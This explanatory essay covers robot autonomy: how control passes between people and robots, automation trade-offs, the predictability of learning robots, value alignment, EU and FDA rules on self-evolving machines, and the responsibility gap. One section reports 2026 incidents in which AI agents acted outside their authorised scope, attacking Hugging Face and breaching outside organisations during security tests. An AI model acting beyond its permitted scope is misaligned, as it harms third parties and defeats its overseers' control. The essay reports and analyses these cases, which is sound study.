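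Refusing autonomy can also lead to avoidable deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves compared allowing driverless cars in the United States once they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, partly because they assumed that the cars would improve faster once in use. The result would not hold if early crashes turned the public against the technology, or if the first cars were less safe than their makers believed.

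Limiting a robot's autonomy can also harm people who depend on help. Veruggio lists more independent lives among the benefits of assistive robots, but a blind person gains little from a car that needs a licensed driver ready to take over, and a robot that helps someone eat would do little for their independence if a carer had to approve every spoonful. Human autonomy, which is on the Dagstuhl list, can therefore be a reason for more robot autonomy as well as less. However, Araiza-Illan and colleagues warn that purchase and upkeep costs may restrict the benefit to a privileged group.

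Suppose, for example, that the care robot handles 1,000 late tablets in a year and would judge 10 of them wrongly if it acted alone. A nurse who has to approve each decision catches 8 of the 10 mistakes, but 30 times she is too busy to reply before the dose is due, and the resident goes without. Requiring approval therefore prevents 8 wrong doses but causes 30 missed ones. The home should probably keep the nurse's approval for a drug that is dangerous in a double dose. For a mild painkiller, it would do better to let the robot decide within a daily limit and have the nurse review the record each morning.

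## How people and robots share and hand over control

People can divide control with a robot in advance. For example, a care home may let its robot deliver some tablets alone but require it to ask a nurse about others. With many robots, control instead shifts during use. A hospital robot may drive itself down a corridor, let an operator steer it through a door, and then resume driving itself. Handing control to a person works only if that person is ready to take over, or if the robot can operate safely until they are.

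### Shared and traded control

In the 1978 report that introduced the ten-level scale, Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished two ways of dividing control between a person and a computer. Both are active at the same time in *shared control*, while they take turns in *traded control*. A powered wheelchair has shared control if its user steers while software slows it near walls. The hospital robot at the door has traded control, because it stops driving itself while the operator steers.

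With shared control, the person and the software can work against each other. For example, the user may want to pull up close to a dining table while the software treats the table as an obstacle and brakes. Designers therefore have to decide whose input counts for more. Traded control avoids this conflict, but a person who has been doing something else may not know what is happening when they take over.

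Reinmund and colleagues define variable autonomy as an interaction strategy in which a robot's level of autonomy varies during operation as the context changes. Traded control is the simplest form. Shared control need not be variable, since a wheelchair's software may give its user the same help all day. The definition is based on a review of 42 papers from 2010 to 2021, 30 of which defined the idea, under six different names. Some researchers say "adjustable autonomy" when the operator changes the level and "adaptive autonomy" when the robot does, but others use the terms interchangeably.

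In this literature, "adaptive" usually means responsive to circumstances. A robot that calls for help whenever its wheels slip has adaptive autonomy in this sense, even if it follows a fixed rule and never learns. Adapting may also reduce the robot's autonomy, so a very responsive robot may spend most of the day under manual control.

### How control changes hands

If the hospital robot's wheels are turning but it is hardly moving, the gap between its expected and actual speed can trigger a change in its level of autonomy. Reinmund and colleagues call this a system trigger because it comes from the robot's own state. Other triggers come from the task, the operator or the environment. One system in their review took over from operators as the number of vehicles they supervised increased, and another used eye trackers and wristbands to estimate how hard the operator was working.

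Designers must also decide who may change the level of autonomy. With *human initiative*, the robot can ask for help, but only the operator can change the level. With *system initiative*, the software changes it. With *mixed initiative*, either can. Reinmund and colleagues report an experiment in which mixed initiative improved performance and workload in navigation tasks compared with human initiative, though only in simulation.

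The operator then needs to know that the level of autonomy has changed, why it changed and what the robot was doing. A message such as "Help needed" is not enough for someone who was looking at another screen. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes two aids that researchers have tried with people supervising several drones. One plays back what has just happened, and the other shows a timeline with bookmarked events.

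Control has to pass without a gap. If the robot gives up control when it asks the operator to take over, nobody is in control until the operator answers. It is safer for the robot to keep control until the operator accepts. A gap hardly matters for a robot that has stopped in a corridor, but a car at 108 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres every second, so it travels 300 metres during a ten-second warning.

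Designers also have to plan for when nobody responds to a request to take control. The hospital robot can stop and wait, as long as it isn't blocking a fire exit. A drone eventually has to land somewhere. The car industry's levels 3 and 4 differ on this point, since a level 4 car has to reach safety without its driver.

### A rescue robot that loses its radio link

Disaster response is a hard case because the robot may lose its operator when it most needs one. In an example from Reinmund and colleagues, a person steers a rescue robot remotely while the connection is good, and the robot has to act more autonomously when the connection fails. With some invented details, the change might go as follows:

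1. The operator is driving the robot through a collapsed building by video. As the signal weakens, the robot warns her, and she marks the rooms that she wants it to search next.
2. The signal disappears. The robot stops for 30 seconds in case the signal comes back.
3. It then begins to search the marked rooms alone. Its designers have allowed it to drive and to record possible survivors, but not to push rubble, which might fall on someone.
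4. When its battery drops to 40 per cent, or when it finds a survivor, it returns to the last place where it had a signal.
5. The signal returns. The robot stops and waits until the connection has been steady for ten seconds, because control might otherwise pass back and forth several times a minute.
6. It sends the operator a map of where it has been and what it found. She accepts control. If she is busy, the robot stays where it is.

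Only the robot can start the change in step 3, since the operator can no longer reach it. But people made most of the important choices beforehand. Reinmund and colleagues call a system *goal-oriented* if its designers decide in advance when the level will change, and *stimulus-driven* if all such decisions happen during operation. The rescue robot is a hybrid because its limits are fixed, but nobody knows in advance when the signal will fail or what the robot will find.

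On the 1978 scale, the robot goes from about level 1 to about level 10 in half a minute without becoming any more capable. It does less alone than it did with the operator, because permission to move rubble did not pass to the robot or to anyone else. A robot can therefore rate high on autonomy simply because help is unavailable.

The designers could instead make the robot wait for the signal to return. Waiting would protect the robot and avoid mistakes that no one could correct, but a trapped person might die in the meantime. How long the robot should wait depends on how likely the signal is to return and how well the robot searches alone, so the designers could not determine it from tests in an empty building with a perfect signal.

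### What studies of variable autonomy leave out

Most of the research comes from settings much simpler than a collapsed building. Of the 28 experiments that Reinmund and colleagues reviewed, half took place in virtual environments, and the physical ones often used contrived settings such as indoor obstacle courses. Participants included students from the researchers' own universities in eleven experiments and members of the research team in five. Reinmund and colleagues also reported a "sheer absence of qualitative evidence" about people's experiences with these robots.

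The review may have missed some of that evidence, because its search excluded work that did not deal with design and implementation. However, Reinmund and colleagues knew of no qualitative studies that had been extended to variable autonomy. The studies they found looked at people only as operators. None examined how a change in autonomy level feels to a passenger, a bystander or a care-home resident whose robot suddenly starts moving differently.

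The numerical measures are also hard to interpret. Different researchers took how often the autonomy level changed, or the time spent at each level, as a sign of trust, reliance, efficiency or effectiveness. An operator who takes control ten times in an hour may distrust the robot, or may be using it well by stepping in only where she is better at the job. The count is the same in both cases, so researchers would have to ask her why she took control.

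Reinmund and colleagues respond with 11 design guidelines. Seven are about how to run a project and four about the robot, but they are easier to follow by subject:

- *Aims and risks.* Researchers should choose a set of ethical principles, decide what the robot is for beyond performing well, and assess ethical risks. For the assessment they can use BS 8611, a British standard that lists 20 ethical hazards.
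- *People.* They should identify everyone the robot affects, recruit participants who resemble those people, and involve them in designing the study. For a care robot, this means residents, relatives, care workers and doctors.
- *Evaluation.* They should use established measures of things such as workload and trust, together with interviews or observation.
- *Changes of level.* Designers should match the right to start a change to the setting, provide control modes for particular functions, allow flexible changes, and choose suitable triggers.

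The advice on people and evaluation is the easiest to act on, because it corrects specific faults in the studies. The advice on changing the level of autonomy mostly identifies trade-offs. Reinmund and colleagues say that a fixed plan suits regulated or safety-critical work but may stop people and robots from responding to surprises. They recommend a hybrid but don't specify how much of the plan to fix in advance. They also warn that the triggers for these changes can invade privacy. A robot that watches a resident's face for confusion may time its help better, but it has to record her at home.

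Reinmund and colleagues point out that several of the guidelines have already been used successfully, for example in an ethical assessment of a disinfecting robot in an Irish hospital. These uses show that the guidelines are practical, but not that handovers become safer when a team follows all 11. They also say that primary research has yet to investigate how variable autonomy and responsible robotics fit together.

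### Why people struggle to take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* describes the underlying problem. Designers automate work partly because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator has to step in when something unusual happens, which takes more skill than routine work. By then, she has had less practice for months. She also has to watch a machine that seldom requires intervention, which people do badly.

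Mica Endsley, who studies how operators keep track of complex systems, calls a related problem the automation conundrum. Reinmund and colleagues quote her as saying that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. For example, an operator who has seen the hospital robot pass a thousand doors safely has little reason to watch it closely at the next door.

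*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as examples of how operators can fail to regain control, and mentions that one proposed cause is a weaker feeling of being in control. Famous accidents show that the problem can be serious, but they don't show how often it occurs, because successful takeovers get much less attention.

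More reliable automation can still be better overall, despite the conundrum. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot fails 100 times in 10,000 deliveries and its operator catches 90 of the failures, which leaves 10 uncaught. A more reliable robot fails only 10 times in as many deliveries, but its operator has become less attentive and catches 5, which leaves 5 uncaught. The hospital is better off with the second robot, but it cannot assume that the operator will still catch nine failures in ten.

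### Tests of the trade-off

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens performance when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. In that analysis, a system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or also took over later stages, such as choosing an action.

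For each experiment, the meta-analysis calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. A correlation of 1 means the outcome always rose with automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means it did not consistently rise or fall.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
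| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures measure how consistently an outcome moved in one direction, not how far it moved, so a correlation of −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by 34 per cent. The results also varied. Of the nine experiments that tested performance after a failure, five found the expected decline and three found no effect.

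The trade-off was sharper in six experiments comparing systems that analyse information for a person with systems that also select an action. The average correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure appears to rest on only two of the experiments, so it is weak evidence for a general rule, but the idea behind it is still plausible. A rescue robot that highlights possible survivors on a map leaves the operator to choose where to go, and choosing makes her keep track of the building. If the robot also chooses the route, she can stop paying attention without any immediate consequence.

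*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested 204 students on a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to judge whether each pair would come too close. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself. Both versions dealt correctly with 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six. Students with the less automated version resolved the missed conflicts faster, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

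Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes how they felt. Students resolved fewer missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was above their own average, and more when their trust in the automation was above it. The trust result is surprising because trust might make people less watchful, and in an earlier study by the same group, people responded more slowly after their trust rose. Until researchers can explain the difference, it would be unwise to let a robot change its level of autonomy based on its operator's trust. The automation also failed twice every half hour, so the study can't show how people react to a failure after months without one.

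Professionals may cope better with automation than students do. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' situation awareness rose with automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

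Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test, because a valve in the plant failed while the software that helped the crew kept working. Such help may well make a fault easier to manage. They also objected that the awareness measure recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values, and that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion.

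The objection about the valve is convincing, because a study in which the automation never fails cannot measure how well people take over when it does. But Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces, and they call the question open. For now, designers have good reason to expect the trade-off when novices supervise a simple task, but much less basis for predicting its size among experts.

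Varying the level of automation during work may reduce the problem. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies that compared systems that do this with fixed automation or manual control. Safety and failure handling improved by about 0.30 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.05 to 0.55). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the varying system would do better than about 62 per cent of people without it. Workload fell by about 0.50 standard deviations.

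Johnson found the largest benefits when the system responded to the operator's state, such as high workload, and the smallest and least consistent when it responded to poor performance. Operators sometimes resented a machine that took over as soon as they made a mistake. These results are weaker evidence than their precise figures make them look, because the studies rarely measured accidents, and pooling fixed automation with manual control makes it unclear which of the two the systems with varying automation improved on. The results do support the inexpensive step of having a hospital's operators drive the robot by hand for a few minutes each shift, so that they stay in practice and know how it handles.

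### Remote staff and the level of autonomy

A robot can look autonomous to the people around it while someone elsewhere controls it. According to the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018), researchers typically ran therapy robots by remote control, usually without the patient's knowledge. The organisers considered this technique, called Wizard of Oz, unsustainable in the long term and wanted robots to act more autonomously under a therapist's supervision. They thought full autonomy was unrealistic and undesirable because in some therapies every action has to suit the patient and the aims of the treatment.

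Household robots and driverless taxis such as Waymo's can also have remote staff, and their level of autonomy depends on what the staff do. A remote worker is an adviser if the car sends a question about whether a road is closed and keeps steering and braking for itself while it waits for an answer. If the worker steers, the car is remotely operated during that time.

Having a remote adviser does not in itself put a car below level 4 on the industry's scale, because the adviser never takes over the driving. It matters more whether the car stays safe when the adviser doesn't answer. A car that can pull over and wait does, though its passengers may be late. If a car stays safe only because someone is watching the road remotely, that person is doing the driver's job.

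A remote adviser may have seen nothing of the journey before the request for help arrives, so she starts with even less awareness of the situation than a driver who has stopped paying attention. But if the car has stopped safely, she can take a minute to look around through its cameras.

Robots that wait for human help also need enough staff to provide it. Suppose one person looks after 20 robots, and each needs 3 minutes of help an hour. That work fills the whole hour, and robots will queue whenever two requests overlap. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights across a city, many self-driving cars may request help at once, and even a fleet that needs little help on an average day could come to a halt.

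A single autonomy percentage can mislead someone buying a household robot. If a robot does ten hours of chores a week and a remote operator controls it for one of those hours, the maker could call it 90 per cent autonomous. But if that hour includes all the washing-up, the robot has almost no autonomy at that task, and a stranger sees into the kitchen every time the dishes need doing. A more informative test would be to give the robot a week's chores with its usual software but no remote operators, and list the ones it finished.

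## Why adaptive behaviour is hard to predict and approve

Testing a household robot on a week of chores without remote operators shows what it can do with that week's software. If the robot keeps learning, the result soon goes out of date. Learning may let a robot manage with less help, but it also makes tests before release a less reliable guide to its later behaviour. Manufacturers, inspectors and lawmakers therefore have weaker evidence for deciding how much learning to allow.

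### What a test before release can show

An inspector watches a hospital robot make 3,000 deliveries without a collision. If it really collided once in every 1,000 deliveries, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The inspector can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided that later deliveries resemble those in the test and the robot does not change.

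A robot with fixed rules stays the same, apart from wear. But suppose a hospital delivery robot makes 100 deliveries a day and updates its rules every night. In a 30-day test, an inspector watches 30 slightly different versions of the robot make 100 deliveries each. If a version makes its 100 deliveries without a collision, that supports only the claim that it collides in fewer than about 3 deliveries in 100, and the hospital will be using a later version that nobody has tested. The updates may well have made the robot safer, but the test cannot establish that, and a single bad update could reverse the gain.

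### New surroundings, continued learning and self-chosen goals

Even a robot that never learns can behave unexpectedly in new surroundings. A freshly polished floor may reflect the robot's laser beam and make a wall seem further away than it is. More varied testing helps, because engineers can reproduce the fault, correct it and add shiny floors to the next test.

A robot that keeps learning is harder to test because its response also depends on its past. Suppose one of two identical robots goes to a hospital ward where staff always step aside for it. If it learns to drive close to people, it may also drive close to a patient on crutches, while the other robot keeps its distance. Testers would have to cover different histories as well as different situations. If each day brings one of only ten kinds of experience, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 days.

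Self-chosen goals add to the difficulty because testers may not know which skills to examine. Araiza-Illan and colleagues call a robot predictable if its plan matches what an observer expects for a given goal, and less predictable if the observer doesn't know the goal. Someone who knows that a robot arm is clearing the table can guess its next movement. Guessing is much harder if the arm is practising whatever it has lately improved at, as on the top rung of the learning ladder.

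Van Lier and colleagues describe this as a problem of unknowns rather than uncertainties. Engineers can often estimate how likely a motor is to fail, but they cannot assign a probability to a skill nobody has thought of. Simulated scenarios help only a little, since nobody knows how likely each one is. A specific purpose limits where a robot will work, but a general-purpose robot may end up in settings far from any its designers considered.

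Some of a learning robot's behaviour remains easy to predict. Araiza-Illan and colleagues point out that a heavy autonomous truck will keep roughly its present course and speed for the next moment, whatever its software does. An observer can step out of its way without knowing its algorithms. A robot's weight, top speed and reach limit what it can do next, even if nobody knows what it has learned.

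### The case for fixed principles

In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, a University of Ottawa paper, Alaieri and Vellino argue that people can trust a robot with ethical decisions only if they know which principles it applies and the robot applies them deterministically and predictably.

On one account, ethics enters mainly when a robot generates possible actions and selects one. Programmers install the principles for doing this in a top-down design, while in a bottom-up design the robot develops them from training or experience. People come to trust a robot through repeated good experiences with decisions they can predict beforehand and explain afterwards. If a robot changes how it chooses, people may be unable to predict or explain its decisions, so they have less reason to trust it.

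Alaieri and Vellino's main example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the messages Twitter users sent it. Users soon got it to produce racist and sexist remarks, which its programmers had not predicted. They also discuss the Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and whose developers struggled to explain both its mistakes and its best moves. Even when a robot finds the best action in a dilemma too complicated for people to work through, people may wrongly conclude that it behaved unethically unless it can explain itself.

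Tay and AlphaGo illustrate different problems. Tay changed in use, so its programmers could not have tested everything it would later produce. AlphaGo is hard to explain because of what its networks had already learned, and stopping the training would not make them easier to interpret. Even a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, can be unpredictable to anyone who has not run it. Freezing a robot's software lets inspectors repeat a test but does not help them explain the result.

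Whether a robot follows its fixed principles also depends on what it perceives. A care robot with a rule against giving a second dose within four hours will still give one if it fails to recognise that the resident has already taken the first. Principles can conflict too. Alaieri and Vellino mention a robot that has promised to keep a secret but must not deceive anyone, and they accept that it would need a way to resolve such conflicts.

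In the end they recommend combining fixed rules to prevent catastrophic failures with learning within those rules. This is more plausible than requiring every decision to be predictable. People already trust doctors and taxi drivers whose individual decisions they could not predict, partly because they are confident about what doctors and drivers will not do.

### Predictable to whom

Araiza-Illan and colleagues warn that a robot in a public place can be too predictable. If a delivery robot always backs up two metres when someone steps in front of it, a group of teenagers could steer it into the road by stepping forward several times. They would find it harder to steer if it chose at random between waiting, turning and calling an operator.

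This need not conflict with the hybrid that Alaieri and Vellino recommend. An inspector can know that the robot never exceeds walking pace or leaves the pavement, even if a passer-by cannot tell which way it will turn. Araiza-Illan and colleagues therefore want designers to decide how predictable a robot should be to each group of people it affects.

They also suggest that robots should adapt to individual users to become more predictable to them. If a robot learns that a resident expects it to approach from the left, it can do so, and she will find it easier to live with than a robot that never learns. But an inspector will find it harder to predict, because its behaviour now depends on who lives in the flat.

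### Why full alignment may be out of reach

Another response to unpredictability is to give the robot good values and trust it to act well in situations nobody foresaw. The *value alignment problem* is the task of making a system's goals and actions fit human values. Van Lier and colleagues argue that no one can solve it completely, and consider two approaches to it.

One option is to build an artificial moral agent that can tell right from wrong and chooses to do right. Some think this is unrealistic, since it might require something like consciousness. It might not help anyway, because an agent free to choose its own values could choose different ones from ours.

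The other way is to teach the robot a set of values or write them into its software. Here they draw four challenges from earlier work on alignment:

- *Authority.* Not everyone can take part in choosing the values, so who may legitimately choose for the rest?
- *Selection.* A short list of values leaves much open to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts.
- *Change.* People's values change over time, and the robot's may not keep up.
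- *Technical realisation.* Engineers may be unable to encode or teach values with all their background assumptions and exceptions.

Van Lier and colleagues conclude that full alignment is "both theoretically and practically impossible" and that incidents of misalignment will continue.

The challenges don't quite show that full alignment is impossible. Most of them describe what might go wrong, such as the authority failing to represent everyone or the robot falling behind a change in values. These possibilities mean that nobody can guarantee full alignment, but they don't rule it out. If values change, alignment may not last, but a robot could still be aligned on a given day. The technical challenge depends on what engineers can do, so it cannot show that alignment is impossible in theory.

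Their better argument is that people disagree. If one resident believes that the robot must tell her family when she refuses a tablet, and her neighbour believes that no robot should ever report anyone's refusal to their family, no policy can satisfy both, so full alignment with everybody's values is logically impossible. But a robot could still meet a less ambitious target, such as following rules that the residents had chosen through a fair procedure, even if some of them had voted for different rules.

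Most of what van Lier and colleagues later propose needs only the weaker conclusion, that nobody can guarantee a learning robot will always act on acceptable values. Without that guarantee, people have to decide how much remaining risk they will tolerate.

They also object that a closely aligned robot may still do something unacceptable. For example, one robot might act against its users' wishes in 50 of 10,000 actions, each time by putting a cup on the wrong shelf. Another might do so only once, by giving a double dose of a dangerous drug. Counting these failures would favour the second robot. Supporters of maximising alignment can reply that serious failures should count for more, which removes much of the difference between the two approaches. But weighting by severity doesn't settle who should bear the risk or who may accept it for others.

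### Limited, justified and modifiable risk

Van Lier and colleagues build their proposal on *residual risk*, the potential for harm that remains after people have taken the available precautions. They compare it to the risk in a playground, where children will fall even if the design is careful. Builders can lower the climbing frame and soften the ground, but they also have to ask how often children will fall, which children are most exposed and whether further precautions would be reasonable. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to judge that the residual risk is acceptable, but does not fully specify how to judge this. Van Lier and colleagues set three conditions.

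The risk must be *limited*. Whether it is depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible, what resources the robot can use, and whether small harms could add up. Even a very small chance of a fatal overdose may be intolerable, while a robot that often puts cups on the wrong shelf may be tolerable because anyone can move them back.

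It must be *justified*. A care home could save money with a robot that puts only its frailest residents at risk. Even if the total risk were low, those residents might have had no say and no realistic alternative. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish social acceptance from ethical acceptability, since people sometimes accept a technology only because they lack information or choice.

The assessment must also be *modifiable*. They point out that children have burned themselves on playground equipment as the climate has warmed, though the equipment has not changed. A care home would likewise have to reassess its robot if its residents became frailer, even if the robot had learned nothing new.

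### Four stages of introduction

To meet these conditions, van Lier and colleagues propose introducing robots gradually, as a social experiment that people can adapt or stop. Drawing on work that compares robots with animals, they want people to know how a robot may be unpredictable, but do not expect anyone to foresee its every action. For example, a dog owner knows roughly how fast the dog runs and that it cannot open the gate, but cannot tell when it will chase a cat.

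The framework has four stages:

1. *System alignment.* Developers make the robot robust, and where possible able to work despite faults, and test it. They also match its appearance to its abilities, for example by removing eyes that cannot see. Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot looks human but can move its joints in ways that people cannot, so a bystander may misjudge where it will move next. If developers cannot avoid a mismatch, they should demonstrate and explain it.
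2. *Context alignment.* Experts on the intended setting list what could go wrong there. They may accept the risk, reject the robot for that use, or ask for changes to the robot or its surroundings. They should reshape the surroundings only if the robot is the preferred option for a job worth doing, because the changes can burden workers.
3. *Normative alignment.* An organisation such as a hospital or museum introduces the robot step by step, under several levels of oversight. Staff and others affected find out which learned behaviours are useful and phase out the rest. The result is an "authorized envelope" that limits what the robot may learn later.
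4. *Individual alignment.* Only then may people use the robot at home, within its assigned use and the envelope. As with exotic pets, some robots might require a licence or training. A monitoring team could remove a robot that malfunctions, and insurance could compensate the people it harms.

The order of the stages is sensible, since a hospital can stop a bad experiment more easily than a person living alone can. But the framework faces some of the same challenges that van Lier and colleagues raise against alignment. Someone has to choose the experts, which raises the problem of authority again. Van Lier and colleagues also want the envelope to contain behaviour acceptable to all, though they argued earlier that people's values conflict. Behaviour that was safe in a staffed hospital may also be dangerous in a flat with steep stairs and pets.

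Van Lier and colleagues leave open who would oversee the stages and what legislation would enforce them. They report no trial of the framework, so it is a reasoned proposal, and nobody has measured its effect on accidents. They also leave for later work how it would apply to systems with less tangible bodies, such as agents built on language models.

### Software agents that left their authorised scope

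Software agents can be hard to keep within set limits even during a test, as incidents in 2026 showed. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded that in July a group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month, as Anadolu Agency reported, that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured security tests. In both cases people had set up the tests, and the agents acted on outside organisations that were not meant to be targets. These incidents show that writing down a system's permitted scope is not enough to enforce it, though they do not show that learning after release caused the behaviour.

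### The EU's limits on "self-evolving behaviour"

A hospital robot's permitted scope is easier to enforce because it can be set as physical limits on speed, reach and location. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, uses such limits. It will apply from 20 January 2027, and a Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms that a July 2026 amendment did not change this date. The regulation covers many robots but excludes motor vehicles, weapons and many household appliances.

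The Regulation allows machines to learn, but sets conditions. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", manufacturers must assess the hazards they can foresee from the way they intend the behaviour to evolve. The control system must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space" and let people correct it at all times to keep it safe. It must also allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the data must be kept for a year. Finally, it must prevent any change to the machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether the change comes from an operator or from the machine's own learning.

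The rules are stricter when a learning system performs a safety function, such as detecting a person in the machine's path. A third party must then assess the system, according to *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learning out of safety functions. For example, a robot can learn its routes while a separate controller with fixed rules controls the brakes.

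### A permitted and a forbidden change

Take a hospital robot with these invented details. It may travel at 1 metre a second on three mapped floors, and it brakes when a person is 0.5 metres ahead. It needs 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 2 metres a second every second, so its stopping distance is

1 × 0.2 + 1² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.45 metres,

which leaves 5 centimetres to spare if the person stands still.

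During its first month, the robot learns that one corridor is crowded at visiting time and starts using another on the same floor. The manufacturer planned for this kind of learning and assessed every mapped corridor, including those patients use at night. The new route stays within the robot's task and movement space and does not change its braking rule, so the change is permitted.

The robot could also learn that people usually step aside and that it delivers faster by waiting to brake until it is 0.2 metres from them. It would then reach a person who stood still just as its brakes came on, because it travels 0.2 metres while reacting. The control system has to prevent this change, even if the robot has made a thousand deliveries without hitting anyone. It must also stop the robot from learning a shortcut through an unmapped area.

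People can make unsafe changes too. If a hospital technician raised the top speed to 1.5 metres a second, the stopping distance would grow to about 0.86 metres, and the robot would need to detect people from further away. If the manufacturer had not planned for the change, and making the higher speed safe required a new protective device that altered the safety control system, the change would legally count as a "substantial modification". The hospital would then have to take on a manufacturer's duties, including a new assessment of the robot.

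### Changes agreed in advance

The AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn. As adopted in 2024, it does not treat later changes to a system and its performance as substantial modifications if the provider specified and documented them at the first assessment. Other changes may require a new assessment. The provider must also reduce the risk that the system will learn from its own biased outputs.

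The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, removed machinery from the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until those requirements apply, manufacturers of learning robots will mainly follow the rules on self-evolving behaviour. The amendment also creates a separate category for AI systems that learn from their environment. Inspection bodies will use this category when they apply for authority to assess such systems under the AI Act.

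The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses *predetermined change control plans* for medical devices. Under guidance finalised in December 2024 for devices with AI software, a manufacturer describes its intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. For example, the maker of an ultrasound robot might agree to retrain its image software on pictures from new scanners, provided that accuracy on a fixed set of test images did not fall. The plan could not cover using the robot to diagnose a different disease, because the device must keep its intended use.

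Such plans suit continued learning towards a known goal, because the manufacturer can say what will change and how to check it. They also help with anticipated changes in surroundings, such as a different scanner. They work much less well when a robot chooses its own goals, because the manufacturer cannot describe or write a test for a skill it does not expect the robot to acquire. The manufacturer can still limit the robot's force, speed and working area, but a robot that must keep to a defined task has little room for open-ended learning.

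Van Lier and colleagues would let an organisation discover the right limits by trying out the robot, but the Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to set limits first. The Regulation exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, but a working hospital ward is probably not a laboratory. A manufacturer trying out an open-ended robot on a ward would therefore need to define its task and movement space before the staff had found out what it was useful for.

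## Whether responsibility shifts as autonomy rises

Limiting where a learning robot may go and how fast it may move makes accidents rarer but can't prevent them all. When a robot hurts someone in a way its maker did not foresee, people want to know who is responsible. They often confuse the claim that a more autonomous robot is itself more responsible for what it does with the claim that its makers and users are less responsible. Neither claim implies the other. Several people can each be fully to blame for one injury, so holding the robot more responsible need not make anyone else less so. The makers could also become less responsible without the robot becoming more so, since some harms, such as a lightning strike, are nobody's fault.

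### From learning machines to a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) makes the best-known argument that autonomy takes responsibility away from people. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for being held responsible.

With an ordinary machine, the operating manual divides responsibility. It tells the operator what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement:

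1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. Programmers lose control as their methods change. They can read and correct every line of a conventional program, but they can discover what a neural network has learned only by testing it. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program itself.
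3. If a machine goes on learning at work, its surroundings shape its behaviour, and its makers cannot predict or control those surroundings.
4. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so some of its errors are a condition of learning and not faults in the product.
5. People often cannot supervise it, because it has information they lack, works too fast for them, or does a job for which no expert is available.
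6. So nobody has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.

He adds that giving up these machines is unrealistic because fixed programs cannot handle tasks as complicated as planetary exploration or traffic control.

One of his examples is a learning lift that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. In another, a robot dog learns to save battery power by galloping, and runs into a child.

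The argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one Matthias draws. The lift's maker could not have known that it would strand this executive on this day, but did know that a lift that learns by trial and error would sometimes strand people, and sold it anyway. In a footnote, Matthias accepts that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but it may be the main one for the executive. Matthias also sets aside statistical knowledge of a machine's errors, because it does not guarantee that any given action will go well. Yet such knowledge is often enough to make people blameworthy. For example, a driver who races past a school is to blame even though he cannot know which child he will hit, or whether he will hit one.

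In the remaining case, the risk was worth taking, everyone took proper care, and the machine still did harm. This can happen even when the machine does not learn. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a Mars vehicle from Earth with a 20-minute signal delay and loses it in a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Learning machines may make such cases more common, but showing that these cases are a new kind of problem requires further argument.

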